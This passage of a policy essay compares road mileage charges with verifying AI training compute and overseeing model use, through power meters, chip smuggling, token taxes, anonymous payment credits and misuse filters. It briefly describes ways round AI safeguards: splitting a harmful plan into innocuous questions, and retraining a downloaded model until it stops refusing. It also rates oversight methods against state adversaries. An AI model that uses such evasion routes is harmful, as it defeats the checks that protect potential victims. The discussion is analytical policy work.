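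Baker and colleagues would keep these logs in the data centre, where inspectors could read them with the operator's staff present, as nuclear inspectors do. The verifier would need to take away only a total, or a finding that the readings matched the declaration.

Some of the sensors that would most improve the estimate are also the most intrusive. An antenna could measure the chip's clock speed, which a power meter can't, but Kimpson and colleagues note that other researchers have worked out a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic field. The Chicago researcher cites similar work that extracted information about a model's parameters from power and heat readings. An operator would have good reason to insist that raw readings from these sensors never leave the site.

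The gateway moves the privacy risk from the verifier to the operator. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of output a year. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The operator would have to keep its customers' conversations for as long as the agreement required, even though the verifier would check only a tiny sample. Oregon's mileage charge, by contrast, has a 30-day deletion rule.

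The verifier could limit this by choosing its sample every week and letting the operator delete the rest, but it could not then check the deleted records if it became suspicious later. A regulator interested only in training could more simply exempt data centres that serve the public, although an operator could then try to train a model in one of them.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues do not expect any one sensor to settle whether a country is keeping an agreement. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

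1. Security features inside AI chips.
2. Network taps.
3. Analogue sensors, such as power meters.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence work.

The gateway belongs to the second layer and the power methods to the third. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but operators could probably get round the first three until researchers solve many problems. The later β calculations support combining the layers, because power alone leaves a very wide range and most of the improvement comes from information that a power meter cannot supply.

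A power meter could also just count the hours that chips are switched on. The verifier would compare those hours with the time an efficient operator would need for the declared work. The verifier wouldn't have to know the energy per operation, but an honest company with inefficient software would appear to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such companies technical help, which would also lower their electricity bills.

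The layers that rely on people need no new hardware. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, Meta 529 on Llama 3 and Google 1,254 on Gemini. A government could still confine a secret project to a few loyal staff, and Baker and colleagues warn that automation may reduce the number of people who know what a data centre is being used for. But witnesses can report a site where the verifier has no sensors.

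## How usage escapes the meter, and what deters it

A driver can escape a mileage charge by falsifying the reading, using a car the authority does not know it should charge, or arranging her driving so the charge does not apply. A company that has to report its compute can likewise give a false total, use chips the regulator does not know about, or build its model in a way the rule does not cover. The last of these may be legal. Road agencies have measured some of this evasion. For compute, the best evidence is on smuggled chips.

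### False readings and unpaid charges on the road

Odometer fraud is common. Carfax, which sells vehicle histories, estimates that 2.45 million cars on American roads have rolled-back odometers, according to Claims Journal's *Odometer Fraud Sees 14% Jump in the Past Year* (2025). That is a little under 1% of the country's vehicles. WisDOT's *Wisconsin DMV identified nearly 6,000 vehicles with odometer rollback* (2025) reports that state investigators found signs of rollback on 5,961 vehicles in 2024, up from 1,736 in 2023. People usually roll back an odometer to sell a used car for more, and a mileage charge would give owners a second reason to do it.

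Better detection may explain part of both increases. Carfax blames cheap tools that alter digital odometers, but adds that more frequent mileage records now expose more discrepancies. It also has a commercial interest in a high number. Mileage records cannot expose a false reading that is higher than the last one on file. *The Incidence Rate of Odometer Fraud* (2002), a study by the US road safety agency NHTSA, allowed for these hidden cases and estimated about 452,000 frauds a year. That figure covers new cases, whereas Carfax counts every affected car still on the road, so comparing them does not show whether fraud has grown.

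New Zealand has better evidence on evasion of the charge itself. The national transport agency (NZTA)'s *Performance report Q1 2025/26* puts non-compliance at NZ$196.5 million a year, split fairly evenly between light and heavy vehicles. The charges raise about NZ$2 billion a year, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), so non-compliance equals nearly 10% of revenue. NZTA estimates that resolving all of it would bring in only about NZ$119 million.

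Much of this is probably not fraud. The Ministry of Transport partly blames the effort of buying distance in advance. By mid-2025 NZTA had sent 124,000 invoices for unpaid charges that financial year, and nearly half had incurred a penalty for late payment. The agency was recovering 76% of the debt and had written off more than NZ$23 million.

The returns on NZTA's extra enforcement work in the quarter to September 2025 also suggest that many people simply forget to pay:

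| Activity | Cost (NZ$ million) | Net benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to owners of light vehicles | 0.02 | 17.74 |
| Audits of licensed transport operators | 0.42 | 2.34 |
| Debt recovery | 0.44 | 1.26 |
| Invoices based on roadside scales | 0.07 | 1.07 |

Reminders were by far the best value, but audits brought in the most money, a net NZ$0.98 million. All four measures together paid for themselves and produced about NZ$2 million. At that pace they would recover about NZ$8 million a year, only 7% of the revenue NZTA is losing.

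Lorry operators were evading the charge long before this. RNZ (2012), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that they failed to pay almost NZ$51 million in 2010–11, nearly 5% of what the charge raised. The unpaid amount had risen by more than NZ$10 million in a year, and the number of investigations had fallen sharply. Fewer investigations may have led to more evasion, but the agency said it could not be sure of the cause.

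Fuel tax has no such problem, because the government collects it from importers before drivers buy the petrol. The ministry warns that once drivers of petrol cars also pay by distance, a 5% fall in compliance could cost NZ$200 million a year.

### Undeclared machines and smuggled chips

Road agencies can find most undeclared vehicles because cars need number plates. After New Zealand extended its charge to electric and plug-in hybrid cars in 2024, owners paid for 93,261 of the 105,105 affected vehicles by the end of a grace period (NZ Autocar). Compliance later reached 96% (NZTA, 2024), and the agency had a list of the cars whose owners had not paid.

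No comparable register exists for AI chips. The best evidence on chips that escape official view concerns smuggling to China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 22 times the 30,000 chips in the earlier example of a training run, though many of the chips went to small buyers and so do not form 22 hidden clusters of that size. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, which US rules generally allow.

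Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. For the first, it added up court cases and press investigations, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, which gave about 700,000.

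To estimate total smuggling from known cases, Epoch AI has to guess how much of it investigators and journalists have found. Its central assumption is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% possible. Every 100,000 chips in known cases would imply a total of a million if the detection rate were 10%, but only 125,000 if it were 80%.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated 169,000 for the same year, but it borrowed CNAS's method of counting dealers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

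Most of the known cases are still allegations. US prosecutors have accused employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A simple count was enough to reveal the gap of about 50,000, without any data on what the chips were computing, though it does not prove that the missing chips went to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group, used government, trade and company records to trace three likely routes into China, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

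On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged that the company's advanced chips had reached China this way, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

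Nvidia therefore no longer disputes that smuggling happens, but the amount is still only estimated. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's board members.

### Capable models below the threshold

Like fuel tax, a compute threshold becomes a worse measure as technology improves, even if nobody breaks a rule. Developers have good commercial reasons to get more from less training. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, well below the American states' threshold. A year later it would take about 6 × 10^24, below the European threshold too.

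Developers can also stay below a threshold by building on existing models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to do this, including fine-tuning a pre-trained model, reusing parts of other models and expanding a model. In each case, earlier training has already produced much of the capability. State laws count a developer's own fine-tuning towards the total, but a company that starts from someone else's published model may have to count only its own additions.

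A model can make up for less training by using more compute at inference, either by reasoning at greater length or by producing many answers and keeping the best. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 with enough extra inference.

The earlier formulas give a rough estimate of when this would save compute. The large model in the first example had 500 billion parameters and took about 10^26 FLOP to train. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the text, takes about 10^24 FLOP. At 2N FLOP per token, the large model uses 10^15 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, and the small one uses 10^14. Suppose the small model matches the large one if it makes 100 attempts at each question. It then uses 10^16 FLOP per answer, ten times as much as the large model. But training it took nearly 10^26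 fewer FLOP, so it uses less compute in total until it has answered about 11 billion questions.

A public chatbot could pass that number fairly quickly, but a group that wanted a model for one narrow purpose, such as finding flaws in software, might never come near it. So developers with few questions to ask are the most likely to find this trade worthwhile, and a few questions can be enough to do harm. Ansari finds that neither the European threshold nor the revoked American one counts inference.

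Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are short-sighted. In Ansari's summary, she objects that the thresholds ignore improvements made at inference and assume a stable link between training compute and capability that the evidence does not support. More training compute also does not always mean more risk.

Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold is a first filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny, not a measure of how dangerous they are. Ansari accepts this, but thinks regulators also need ways to oversee models in use. Other researchers he cites want models to be tested for what they can do and monitored after release.

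The reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, because closer scrutiny can clear them, but dangerous models below it never get that scrutiny. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but it would also cover universities and small companies. The filter is therefore reliable only if dangerous models need large training runs, an assumption Hooker disputes. Road agencies solved a similar problem by counting miles instead of fuel, but AI regulators have no equally simple unit for capability.

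### Whether the penalty exceeds the gain

A fine deters someone who cares only about money if

p × F > G

Here p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain from breaking the rule.

This condition is hard to meet even for small frauds. NZTA reports that the owner of a New Zealand courier company tampered with the odometers of three vehicles to avoid NZ$15,000 in charges. He was fined NZ$6,500 and still had to pay the charges, so getting caught cost him NZ$21,500. Leaving aside legal bills and a criminal record, that would have deterred him only if he had expected at least about a 70% chance of detection (15,000 / 21,500).

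The condition is much harder to meet for a large training run. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example costs about $139 million, for 69 million chip-hours at $2 each. New York's law caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. Even if detection were certain, the fine would add only 0.7% to the cost of the run.

If a law banned runs of this size, the gain from hiding one would be the profit the company expected from the model, not the cost of the run. Suppose the profit is 10% of the cost, or $13.9 million, and the chance of detection is 25%, which is Epoch AI's central assumption for smuggling. The fine would then have to exceed $55 million to deter the company.

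New York's law requires safety plans and incident reports but contains no such ban, so a company that ignores it saves the cost of that work. If the work costs $200,000, a $1 million fine is enough to deter the company when the chance of detection is above 20%. But a company might also hide a serious incident to protect a model that cost $139 million, and the same fine would then be far too small to deter it.

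Regulators can raise the probability of catching a cheat with random checks, as in the cryptographic toll schemes, but that probability cannot go above 1. If the gain from cheating is bigger than the fine, no amount of checking makes the fine a sufficient deterrent, and regulators have to raise the penalty or reduce the gain.

The fuel-pump meter described earlier reduced the gain from tampering, since a driver who broke her tag would pay fuel tax instead. The National Academies suggested raising the fuel tax well above the mileage charge once every car had a tag, so that tampering would cost drivers money. A compute regulator could similarly assume that any chip-hours a company could not account for had gone into training, which would give the company a reason to keep good records. This would work only for chips the regulator knew about.

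### What else deters a large firm

Losing the right to operate can cost a company far more than any fine. In New Zealand, the transport agency revoked the licence of an Auckland haulier whose company owed about NZ$1 million in road charges, and the High Court upheld the decision, according to the legal blog nzbloglex (2025). An investigation had found shortfalls on 39 of the company's 52 vehicles. But the threat of losing the licence had not deterred the company, which was also behind on its taxes and could not refinance its debts. An AI start-up that expects to run out of money before its next model is ready may be just as hard to deter.

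Exclusion from the European market would usually matter more to an established developer than a fine of $1 million. The EU's AI Office can ask a developer to withdraw a model in serious cases. But a regulator may hesitate to use that power against a service with hundreds of millions of users, and a company that expects this hesitation will take the threat less seriously.

Contracts can have a similar effect without a court case. A cloud provider can cut off a customer that breaks its terms, and a chipmaker can refuse further sales. But both lose revenue when they do so, which weakens the deterrent. Contracts also do little to deter a company that already owns all the chips it needs.

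Bad publicity matters most to firms with a reputation to protect, so it may make Nvidia more careful about its customers but will hardly deter smugglers. House lawmakers questioned Huang for more than 11 hours two days before the Senate hearing, which few chief executives would want to go through, though Nvidia says it followed the rules. But the people in the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists include brokers known only by a first name and an unnamed college student, who can disappear or start again under another name.

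Whistleblowers may be the most useful of these deterrents, because they raise the chance of detection without any meter. If each of 300 people who know about a hidden training run has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18%. The calculation assumes that they decide independently, which probably overstates the chance of a report, since colleagues often have the same loyalties and own stock in the company. Even so, a large firm has good reason not to ask hundreds of employees to keep an illegal secret.

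### Whether a more intrusive meter would help

More data helps most against false readings, but the data need not reveal much. Frequent mileage records expose odometer rollbacks because each reading must be consistent with earlier ones, and the records don't have to include locations. For compute, electricity bills and chip purchases could expose a careless false report, though power readings leave room to hide a lot of computation.

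New Zealand is also trying closer surveillance of lorries, whose charges depend on weight as well as distance. NZTA's *Invoicing for RUC with data from weigh-in-motion scales* describes 12 sites with scales in the road and cameras that read number plates. The sites are due to monitor 10 million lorry trips and cover 46% of the distance heavy vehicles travel each year. Unlike an odometer, the scales can detect overloaded lorries. So far they have returned much less per dollar than audits or reminders. The return may improve as the programme grows, and the sites are also meant to protect the roads from damage.

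A regulator could record every operation on a company's registered chips and still miss a warehouse full of unregistered ones. Sales records, import data, site inspections and a register of owners are more useful for finding these, and none of them involves reading code or prompts.

Smuggled chips are a partial exception, because many of them start out with legal owners. If chips had to confirm their location periodically, a smuggled chip would be noticed when it stopped responding or reported from the wrong country. The check would need only the chip's location, not information about what it is doing.

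More detailed metering of training would help least with capable models that need little training compute, because even a perfectly accurate reading could fall below the threshold. A regulator would learn more by testing the finished model, which requires access to the model but not to its users' conversations. If the capability comes from heavy inference, the regulator would also need to know how much compute people use to run the model.

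## Counting and charging for the use of AI models

AI companies already count how much people use their models, because most of them bill by the token. According to Ansari, the large providers return a usage record with each answer, listing the tokens in the request, in the answer and in any reasoning the model did in between. A government that wanted a usage total could use these counts instead of installing its own meter, but it would need to decide who may see them and in how much detail.

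The amount of detail a meter records matters more for the use of models than for training. A developer runs a few very large training jobs, and the secrets in them are mostly commercial. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, who ask about their symptoms, their marriages and their employers' unreleased products. A mileage meter can count miles without recording the car's location, but a model has to process the text of a question to answer it, so the provider always receives the activity record. Privacy therefore depends on what the provider does with that record.

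Governments and companies have four main reasons to measure the use of models, and each needs different data.

| Purpose | Data needed | Data not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Charging | Total use or spending per billing period, and the customer's country for a national tax | Text, or the time of each request |
| Statistics | Counts by type of use, across many people | Names |
| Limits on volume | A running count for each account | Text |
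| Detecting misuse | Text, and an identity if somebody is going to act on it | Requests that raise no suspicion, once checked |

To enforce a limit on volume, a provider has to measure usage frequently. Ansari reports that Anthropic lets its newest business customers send up to 50 requests a minute and its largest standard customers up to 4,000. The company can delete each count at the end of the minute, so it need not build up a record of each customer's activity. But customers can evade the limit by opening many accounts, so a provider that wants the limit to be effective also has to find out which accounts belong to the same person.

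### Token taxes

The closest AI parallel to a road usage charge is a token tax, a surcharge on model use collected at the point of sale. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to work out how to run one. They fear that AI will replace workers, whose taxed wages supply much of government revenue, just as electric cars replace taxed petrol.

In their example, a company that sells $1 of tokens under a 10% tax owes the government 10 cents. If someone used 3 million tokens in June at $10 per million, the bill would be $30 and the tax $3. The company could add up the tax for all its customers in a country and report only the total. If it sold $40 million of tokens in Greece, it would owe Greece $4 million, and the Greek tax office would not need to know any customer's name.

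A token tax looks more like the old fuel tax than like a mileage charge, because the government would collect it from a small number of sellers. The government would not need an account for every user and would learn nothing about individuals. This should also keep collection cheap.

The revenue would go to the customer's country rather than the data centre's, so countries with no AI industry would get a share, and a company could not escape the tax by moving its servers. The seller needs to know each customer's country, which it normally has from the billing address. This is much less information than Oregon's account managers need to separate miles driven in different states.

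Exemptions would require slightly more data. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. They would also exempt AI companies with revenue below a set level. Sellers would have to record which customers were businesses, as they often do for value added tax. But the business exemption fits poorly with the purpose of the tax. A bank that replaced 500 clerks with AI agents would apparently owe nothing, because it would be using tokens to produce its own services, while a student who wanted help with an essay would pay.

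### Tokens are a poor unit of tax

Tokens are a less uniform unit than miles, because each developer's software splits text in its own way. The same sentence can also take more tokens in one language than in another, so a flat charge per token would tax some people more than others for asking the same question. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different languages and families of models. They worry less about differences between developers, because a tax would encourage companies to use fewer tokens. But that efficiency could also reduce the tax's revenue, as it did with fuel tax.

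A tax set as a percentage of the bill avoids most of this. The auditor can start with the company's sales revenue, and the token count hardly matters. A percentage also works for flat monthly subscriptions, where customers never see a price per token.

Irwin and colleagues describe a percentage tax, but their main argument for taxing tokens instead of FLOP works only if the tax is a fixed amount per token. They imagine a model that writes 1,000 tokens of website code, and an improvement that halves the FLOP it needs. A tax on FLOP would fall by half, although the code replaces as much human work as before, while a fixed charge on the 1,000 tokens would stay the same. But if the company passed on its savings by halving the price, a 10% tax on that price would fall by half too. Irwin and colleagues accept that FLOP may be easier to audit and are open to combining the two taxes.

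### Who would collect it and check the count

An AI company can earn more by overstating token counts to customers, who pay for reasoning tokens they cannot see, and can pay less tax by understating the counts to the government. It could also split the same text into tokens in a different, equally valid way, or secretly answer with a cheaper model.

Irwin and colleagues would make the cloud company that runs the model responsible for collecting the figures and reporting the tax due, much as an account manager does in Oregon. It would check the count in up to three stages:

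1. It compares the reported tokens with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard rate based on the average use of that type of model. They borrow this idea from Norway, which has used such "norm" taxes to limit tax evasion.
3. If that fails too, an outside auditor examines how the model produced its answers.

The second stage resembles Iceland's practice of billing drivers for estimated mileage. Suppose a company reports 500 billion tokens for a billion answers, and the norm for its model is 800 tokens an answer. At $10 per million tokens, the authority would tax it on sales of $8 million instead of $5 million. A company whose answers were shorter than the norm would overpay unless it could prove their length.

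They acknowledge that only the third stage would work today, because nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two. That stage also exposes the most trade secrets. If one firm is both the cloud company and the AI company, as Google is, there is no intermediary to do the checking.

A percentage tax may not need any of this. The company's accounts record what it charged its customers, and tax offices have long experience with accounts. If they wanted more assurance, they could borrow a method from the cryptographic toll meters and get it without anyone opening a real customer's bill. The company would publish a commitment to each customer's bill, and officials could use the commitments' additive property to check that the bills add up to the declared sales. Officials could then buy tokens under ordinary names and check that their own bills were on the list. If the company left out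 5% of its customers at random, 45 test purchases would have a 90% chance of exposing the omission.

### Objections to the tax

Economists have found that innovative firms tend to move to places with lower taxes. Irwin and colleagues reply that governments could exempt small firms and phase the tax in only when AI profits become very large. A tax based on where customers live also gives a company less reason to move, since it would owe the same amount after moving.

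Another objection is that a tax would slow the spread of cheap AI through the economy, which would make everyone better off. The paper's reply is again to wait for very rapid growth before collecting anything. But the paper also argues that governments should act early, before they come to depend on AI revenue and lose interest in their citizens. A legislature could do both by passing the law now and setting a trigger for when collection begins, but it would have to agree on the trigger.

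The largest obstacle may be political. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs because many of the companies were American. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together would be harder to intimidate. They also expect the administrative costs to be small compared with the revenue governments stand to lose, but give no figures for either.

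### Paying without giving a name

Token taxes would keep customers' names from the government, but the AI company would still have them. In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin propose a way for customers to pay for each request without revealing their identity, even to the company.

The user first pays a deposit into a program on the blockchain, which records a fingerprint of a secret key that only her software holds. With each request, her software sends a zero-knowledge proof that one of the recorded deposits is hers and covers the cost, without revealing which one. Each request reserves a maximum price because the company cannot tell in advance how long the answer will be. The company then returns a signed refund for the unused part.

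The proof has to show that

(i + 1) × C ≤ D + R

Here i is the number of requests she has already made, C is the maximum price of a request, D is her deposit and R is the sum of her refunds so far. With a deposit of $10 and a maximum price of 10 cents, she could make 100 requests if each cost the full amount. If each costs 3 cents, she gets a refund of 7 cents every time and can make 331 requests, after which she has 7 cents left, less than the maximum price of another.

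She might try to use one ticket for two requests. The penalty relies on the same geometry as the toll wallet in P4TC. For each ticket, the software derives a slope a from her key k and the ticket number. It also turns the text of the request into a number x, and sends

y = k + a × x

If she reuses the ticket for a different request, the company has two points on the same line and can calculate her key. Anyone who has the key can prove that she cheated and claim her deposit.

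Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit to deter misuse. If a user asks for instructions for building a weapon, the company can destroy this deposit but cannot keep the money, so it gains nothing by inventing violations. The blockchain records each case, so outsiders can count how often a company destroys deposits. However, someone intent on serious harm may be willing to lose the deposit, and an innocent user who lost hers might have to reveal her identity to dispute the decision.

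The scheme would complicate a token tax, because the company would no longer know which countries its customers are in. A government could perhaps tax the deposit instead, as shops might charge tax on a gift card when they sell it.

### What a request still gives away

Anonymous payment hides the payer, but the request may still identify them. In a reply to Crapis and Buterin, an engineer who used to work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, notes that the server's operator can also see the length of each answer and how long each step takes. Those details vary with a person's habits and the subjects they ask about, so software could link a user's requests without breaking any cryptography. The engineer cites a flaw in vLLM, a popular program for running models, in which response times revealed almost perfectly whether two requests began with the same eight tokens. Its developers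 have since fixed it.

The engineer would sell answers in a few fixed sizes, such as 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, at a flat price for each. Requests of the same size would then look alike on the bill, and the company could not cheat on refunds because it would not give any. Users would pay an estimated 20% to 40% more because they would be charged for tokens they did not use. New Zealand's mileage charge, billed in blocks of 1,000 kilometres, also hides some detail, but drivers can use up the whole block.

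The text of a request is harder to disguise. People mention their town, employer and children, and their writing style can identify them even when they leave out such details. Another person who replied to the proposal still saw a benefit in separating requests. If a user asks about a local restaurant and later asks how to overthrow the Iranian government, the company cannot link the second question to the user's neighbourhood.

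This benefit also leads to the strongest safety objection. Someone planning to break into a hospital's network can divide the job into 20 questions that each look harmless. A provider might notice the plan if it could link the questions, but with anonymous credits it couldn't tell that they came from the same person.

If requests were processed inside a sealed part of a chip, even the provider's staff could not read the text. Ansari found that the hardware was on sale, but none of the four large providers he studied offered it for ordinary requests to their models.

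### Twenty ways to oversee the use of models

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari sorts 20 such methods into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to being usable. He relied mainly on product documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and surveyed Amazon's less thoroughly.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Token counts, account identity, rate limits, output filters, suspension of customers |
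| Two to three years away | 2 | Signed proof that a model ran in a sealed part of a chip |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Zero-knowledge proof that a particular model wrote an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy use per request |

A method counts as "deployable now" if a major provider already sells or runs the underlying technology, whether or not a regulator could rely on it. Ansari therefore also rated each method against 12 types of adversary, which combine three levels of resources with four roles: the developer of a model, the company or state that runs it, the user, and someone who retrains it.

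Thirteen of the 20 methods are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against a user with the resources of a state. Against a state that runs the model itself, none is adequate and 17 are inadequate. Such a state would use its own computers, where nobody else's logs, filters or account checks apply.

The three methods with a partial rating in that case are sealed hardware, signatures on a model's instructions to other software, and rate limits. Ansari gives rate limits some credit because the state would still have to use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That seems generous, since a government with enough chips could ignore everyone else's quotas.

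Ansari assigned the ratings himself, and a second person independently rated seven of the 20 methods for readiness. They agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when close ratings counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they did not. Ansari warns against reading much into either number with so few items. The check did not cover the separate set of 240 ratings behind the finding about states.

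Product documents are also better evidence that a feature exists than that it works. These weaknesses matter most for the exact counts. A different rater would probably still arrive at zero for states, because a state can run its own copy.

### How providers study and check use

Companies can learn a lot about how people use a model without anyone reading individual conversations. Anthropic's tool Clio uses the company's own model, Claude, to summarise each conversation and leave out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, drops groups with too few people, and shows staff a description of each remaining group, such as "help with job applications". Irwin and colleagues suggest using companies' data on usage patterns to set the norm rates for a token tax.

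Clio comes close to collecting statistics without activity records, but Anthropic still holds the conversations and software still reads them. Anthropic also runs Clio on some traffic with the results linked to accounts, to find users who break its rules. The safety argument for this is that some abuse is visible only in bulk, such as when hundreds of accounts send nearly identical requests for spam. Linking results to accounts is also a secondary use of the conversations, which users who accept anonymous statistics may not expect.

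Misuse filters examine requests and answers one at a time. Ansari describes four designs. Amazon sells a filter that customers can adjust, Anthropic applies its own on its servers, OpenAI offers a free checking service that developers can call, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four kinds of harm. An automatic filter intrudes very little on privacy if it blocks an answer and keeps no record, but the privacy problem starts when it passes conversations to people.

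Even an accurate filter will flag many innocent conversations, because real threats are rare. Suppose users hold a billion conversations in a week, and a thousand of them reveal a plan to hurt somebody. A filter that catches 99% of the plans and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else will flag 990 plans and about a million harmless conversations. Some of these will be novelists' drafts or messages from people who are frightened of somebody else. Further automatic checks can shorten the list, but each may also discard real plans. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

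Investigators also need records, because a pattern may emerge over several days. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and Google for up to 90, according to Ansari. OpenAI lets approved business customers exclude their content from the logs or have nothing kept at all. Ordinary account holders might value that option just as much, but so would people trying to conceal misuse. A court may order a provider to hand over any records it keeps.

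Identity checks could reduce the need to watch everyone. If a model can find security flaws in software, its provider might refuse such requests by default but allow them for people who prove they do this work professionally. Ansari notes that Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect identity documents and biometric data in defined circumstances, and that Google requires customers to give explicit consent before they use certain advanced models. Most users, however, only have to log in and pay, which is much less than the know-your-customer checks proposed for cloud companies would require.

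The objection to such a check is that it links a legal name, and perhaps a face, to a record of someone's thoughts, and a thief who stole the file would get both. Independent researchers and people without standard documents may also lose access to tools that large firms can use. Limiting the check to a few dangerous capabilities would address much of these concerns, just as a high compute threshold exempts small customers from cloud checks. Requiring the check for every chatbot user would be harder to defend. A provider could also delete the documents after the check and keep only a note that the account passed.

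### Reports to the police

In March 2026, a man in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend, and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and told the FBI, and the police arrested him. Park (2026), reporting for the Korean news site iNews24, writes that the man pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he had not owned the guns he described. No one can know whether he would have carried out the plan, but few people would have wanted the company to stay silent.

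In an earlier case, in June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over activity related to gun violence but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. Victims, families and the provincial government have since sued.

*AI & Law*, a column by a Korean lawyer (Jeong, 2026), sets out what remains in dispute. OpenAI says the conversations justified a suspension but did not meet its higher internal standard for calling the police. The plaintiffs claim that its safety team recommended a report and that executives decided against it, but OpenAI denies this. Nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were or whether a report would have prevented the killings.

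Jeong also identifies an incentive not to search for dangerous conversations. A company that searches may be taking on responsibility for what it finds, so a court could hold it more liable than a company that never looked. Jeong recommends settling in advance who makes the decision and how to weigh a threat's detail, target and timing, and keeping a tamper-proof record of the reasons.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). It has around a billion users, so that is about one referral for every five million. The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the people referred were dangerous. It plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks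 and has published no threshold for doing so (Brinsa, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, 2026).

Canada's government introduced a bill in June 2026 that would regulate chatbots as well as social media. The government's summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, lists a duty to take emergency measures in a crisis but no duty to report users to the police. Companies would have to publish any procedures they have for alerting the police to serious risks, and how often they use them, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The lawyers' network GALA notes that the new regulator could also issue guidance on when to contact the police. A parliamentary committee was still examining the bill in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca expects changes, according to its article *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

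In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, written before the bill appeared, law professor Geist (2026) argues that a message to a chatbot is much like a web search, an email or a text, and deserves the same protection. An earlier Canadian bill exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for most kinds of harmful content. Geist points out that finding dangerous chatbot users would almost inevitably mean analysing private conversations, and that pressure to report quickly leads to too many reports. He would prefer a law that made companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them, which part of the new bill roughly does.

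*Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, argues that unclear duties and large fines would push companies to monitor more and report more to the police, even without an explicit order. A simple calculation supports this concern. If a missed threat could cost a company a $20 million fine and a report costs $20 to write, the company would save money by reporting anyone with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being that threat, while the harm from a mistaken police visit would fall on the innocent person.

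A legislature could correct some of this by setting a high standard for reports, such as a specific and imminent threat to life, and by protecting companies that follow it in good faith. Companies could also publish how many reports they made and how many led to charges. These totals would show whether the practice was working without exposing anyone's conversations.

### Models on a user's own machine

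None of these methods works for a model that somebody downloads and runs at home. The user has no account or bill, and no provider sees her requests. Many developers publish their models' parameters, so she needs only the hardware to run one. Ansari adds that she can retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, whereas she couldn't change filters that run separately on a provider's servers.

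A token tax would miss people who run models on their own hardware, just as a tax on public charging stations misses people who charge their cars at home. Irwin and colleagues suggest registering advanced chips internationally and building monitoring into the hardware. These measures might detect a company running models in its own data centre, but extending them to home computers would mean metering private machines, which Shavit rejected as unethical.

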